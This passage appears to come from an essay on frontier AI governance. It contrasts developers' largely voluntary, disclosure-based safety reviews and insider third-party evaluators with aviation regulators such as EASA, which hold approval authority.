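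Frontier developers have similar internal reviewers, but they usually don't need an authority's approval before release. The legal rules in force in 2026 mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to commission an audit. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to use qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with both.

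In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to admitting third-party evaluators who would work inside the companies. These evaluators could see failed runs, training records and unreleased models, which testers who receive a finished model never see, so they could check the evidence the W-shaped process requires. But the company decides whether to let them in, and they cannot stop a release, whereas EASA can refuse an approval. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that six technology companies signed a White House document the same month, promising to "self-police" AI development.

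Access also depends on working relationships. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, told its oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, but an evaluator who relies on employees to explain the records would have reason to worry.

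OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one developer's policy blueprint, notes that the blueprint relies on private assessors to do the checking, an industry that would have to start from scratch. It suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Aviation companies also help write their standards, through EUROCAE and SAE, but EASA decides whether to accept them.
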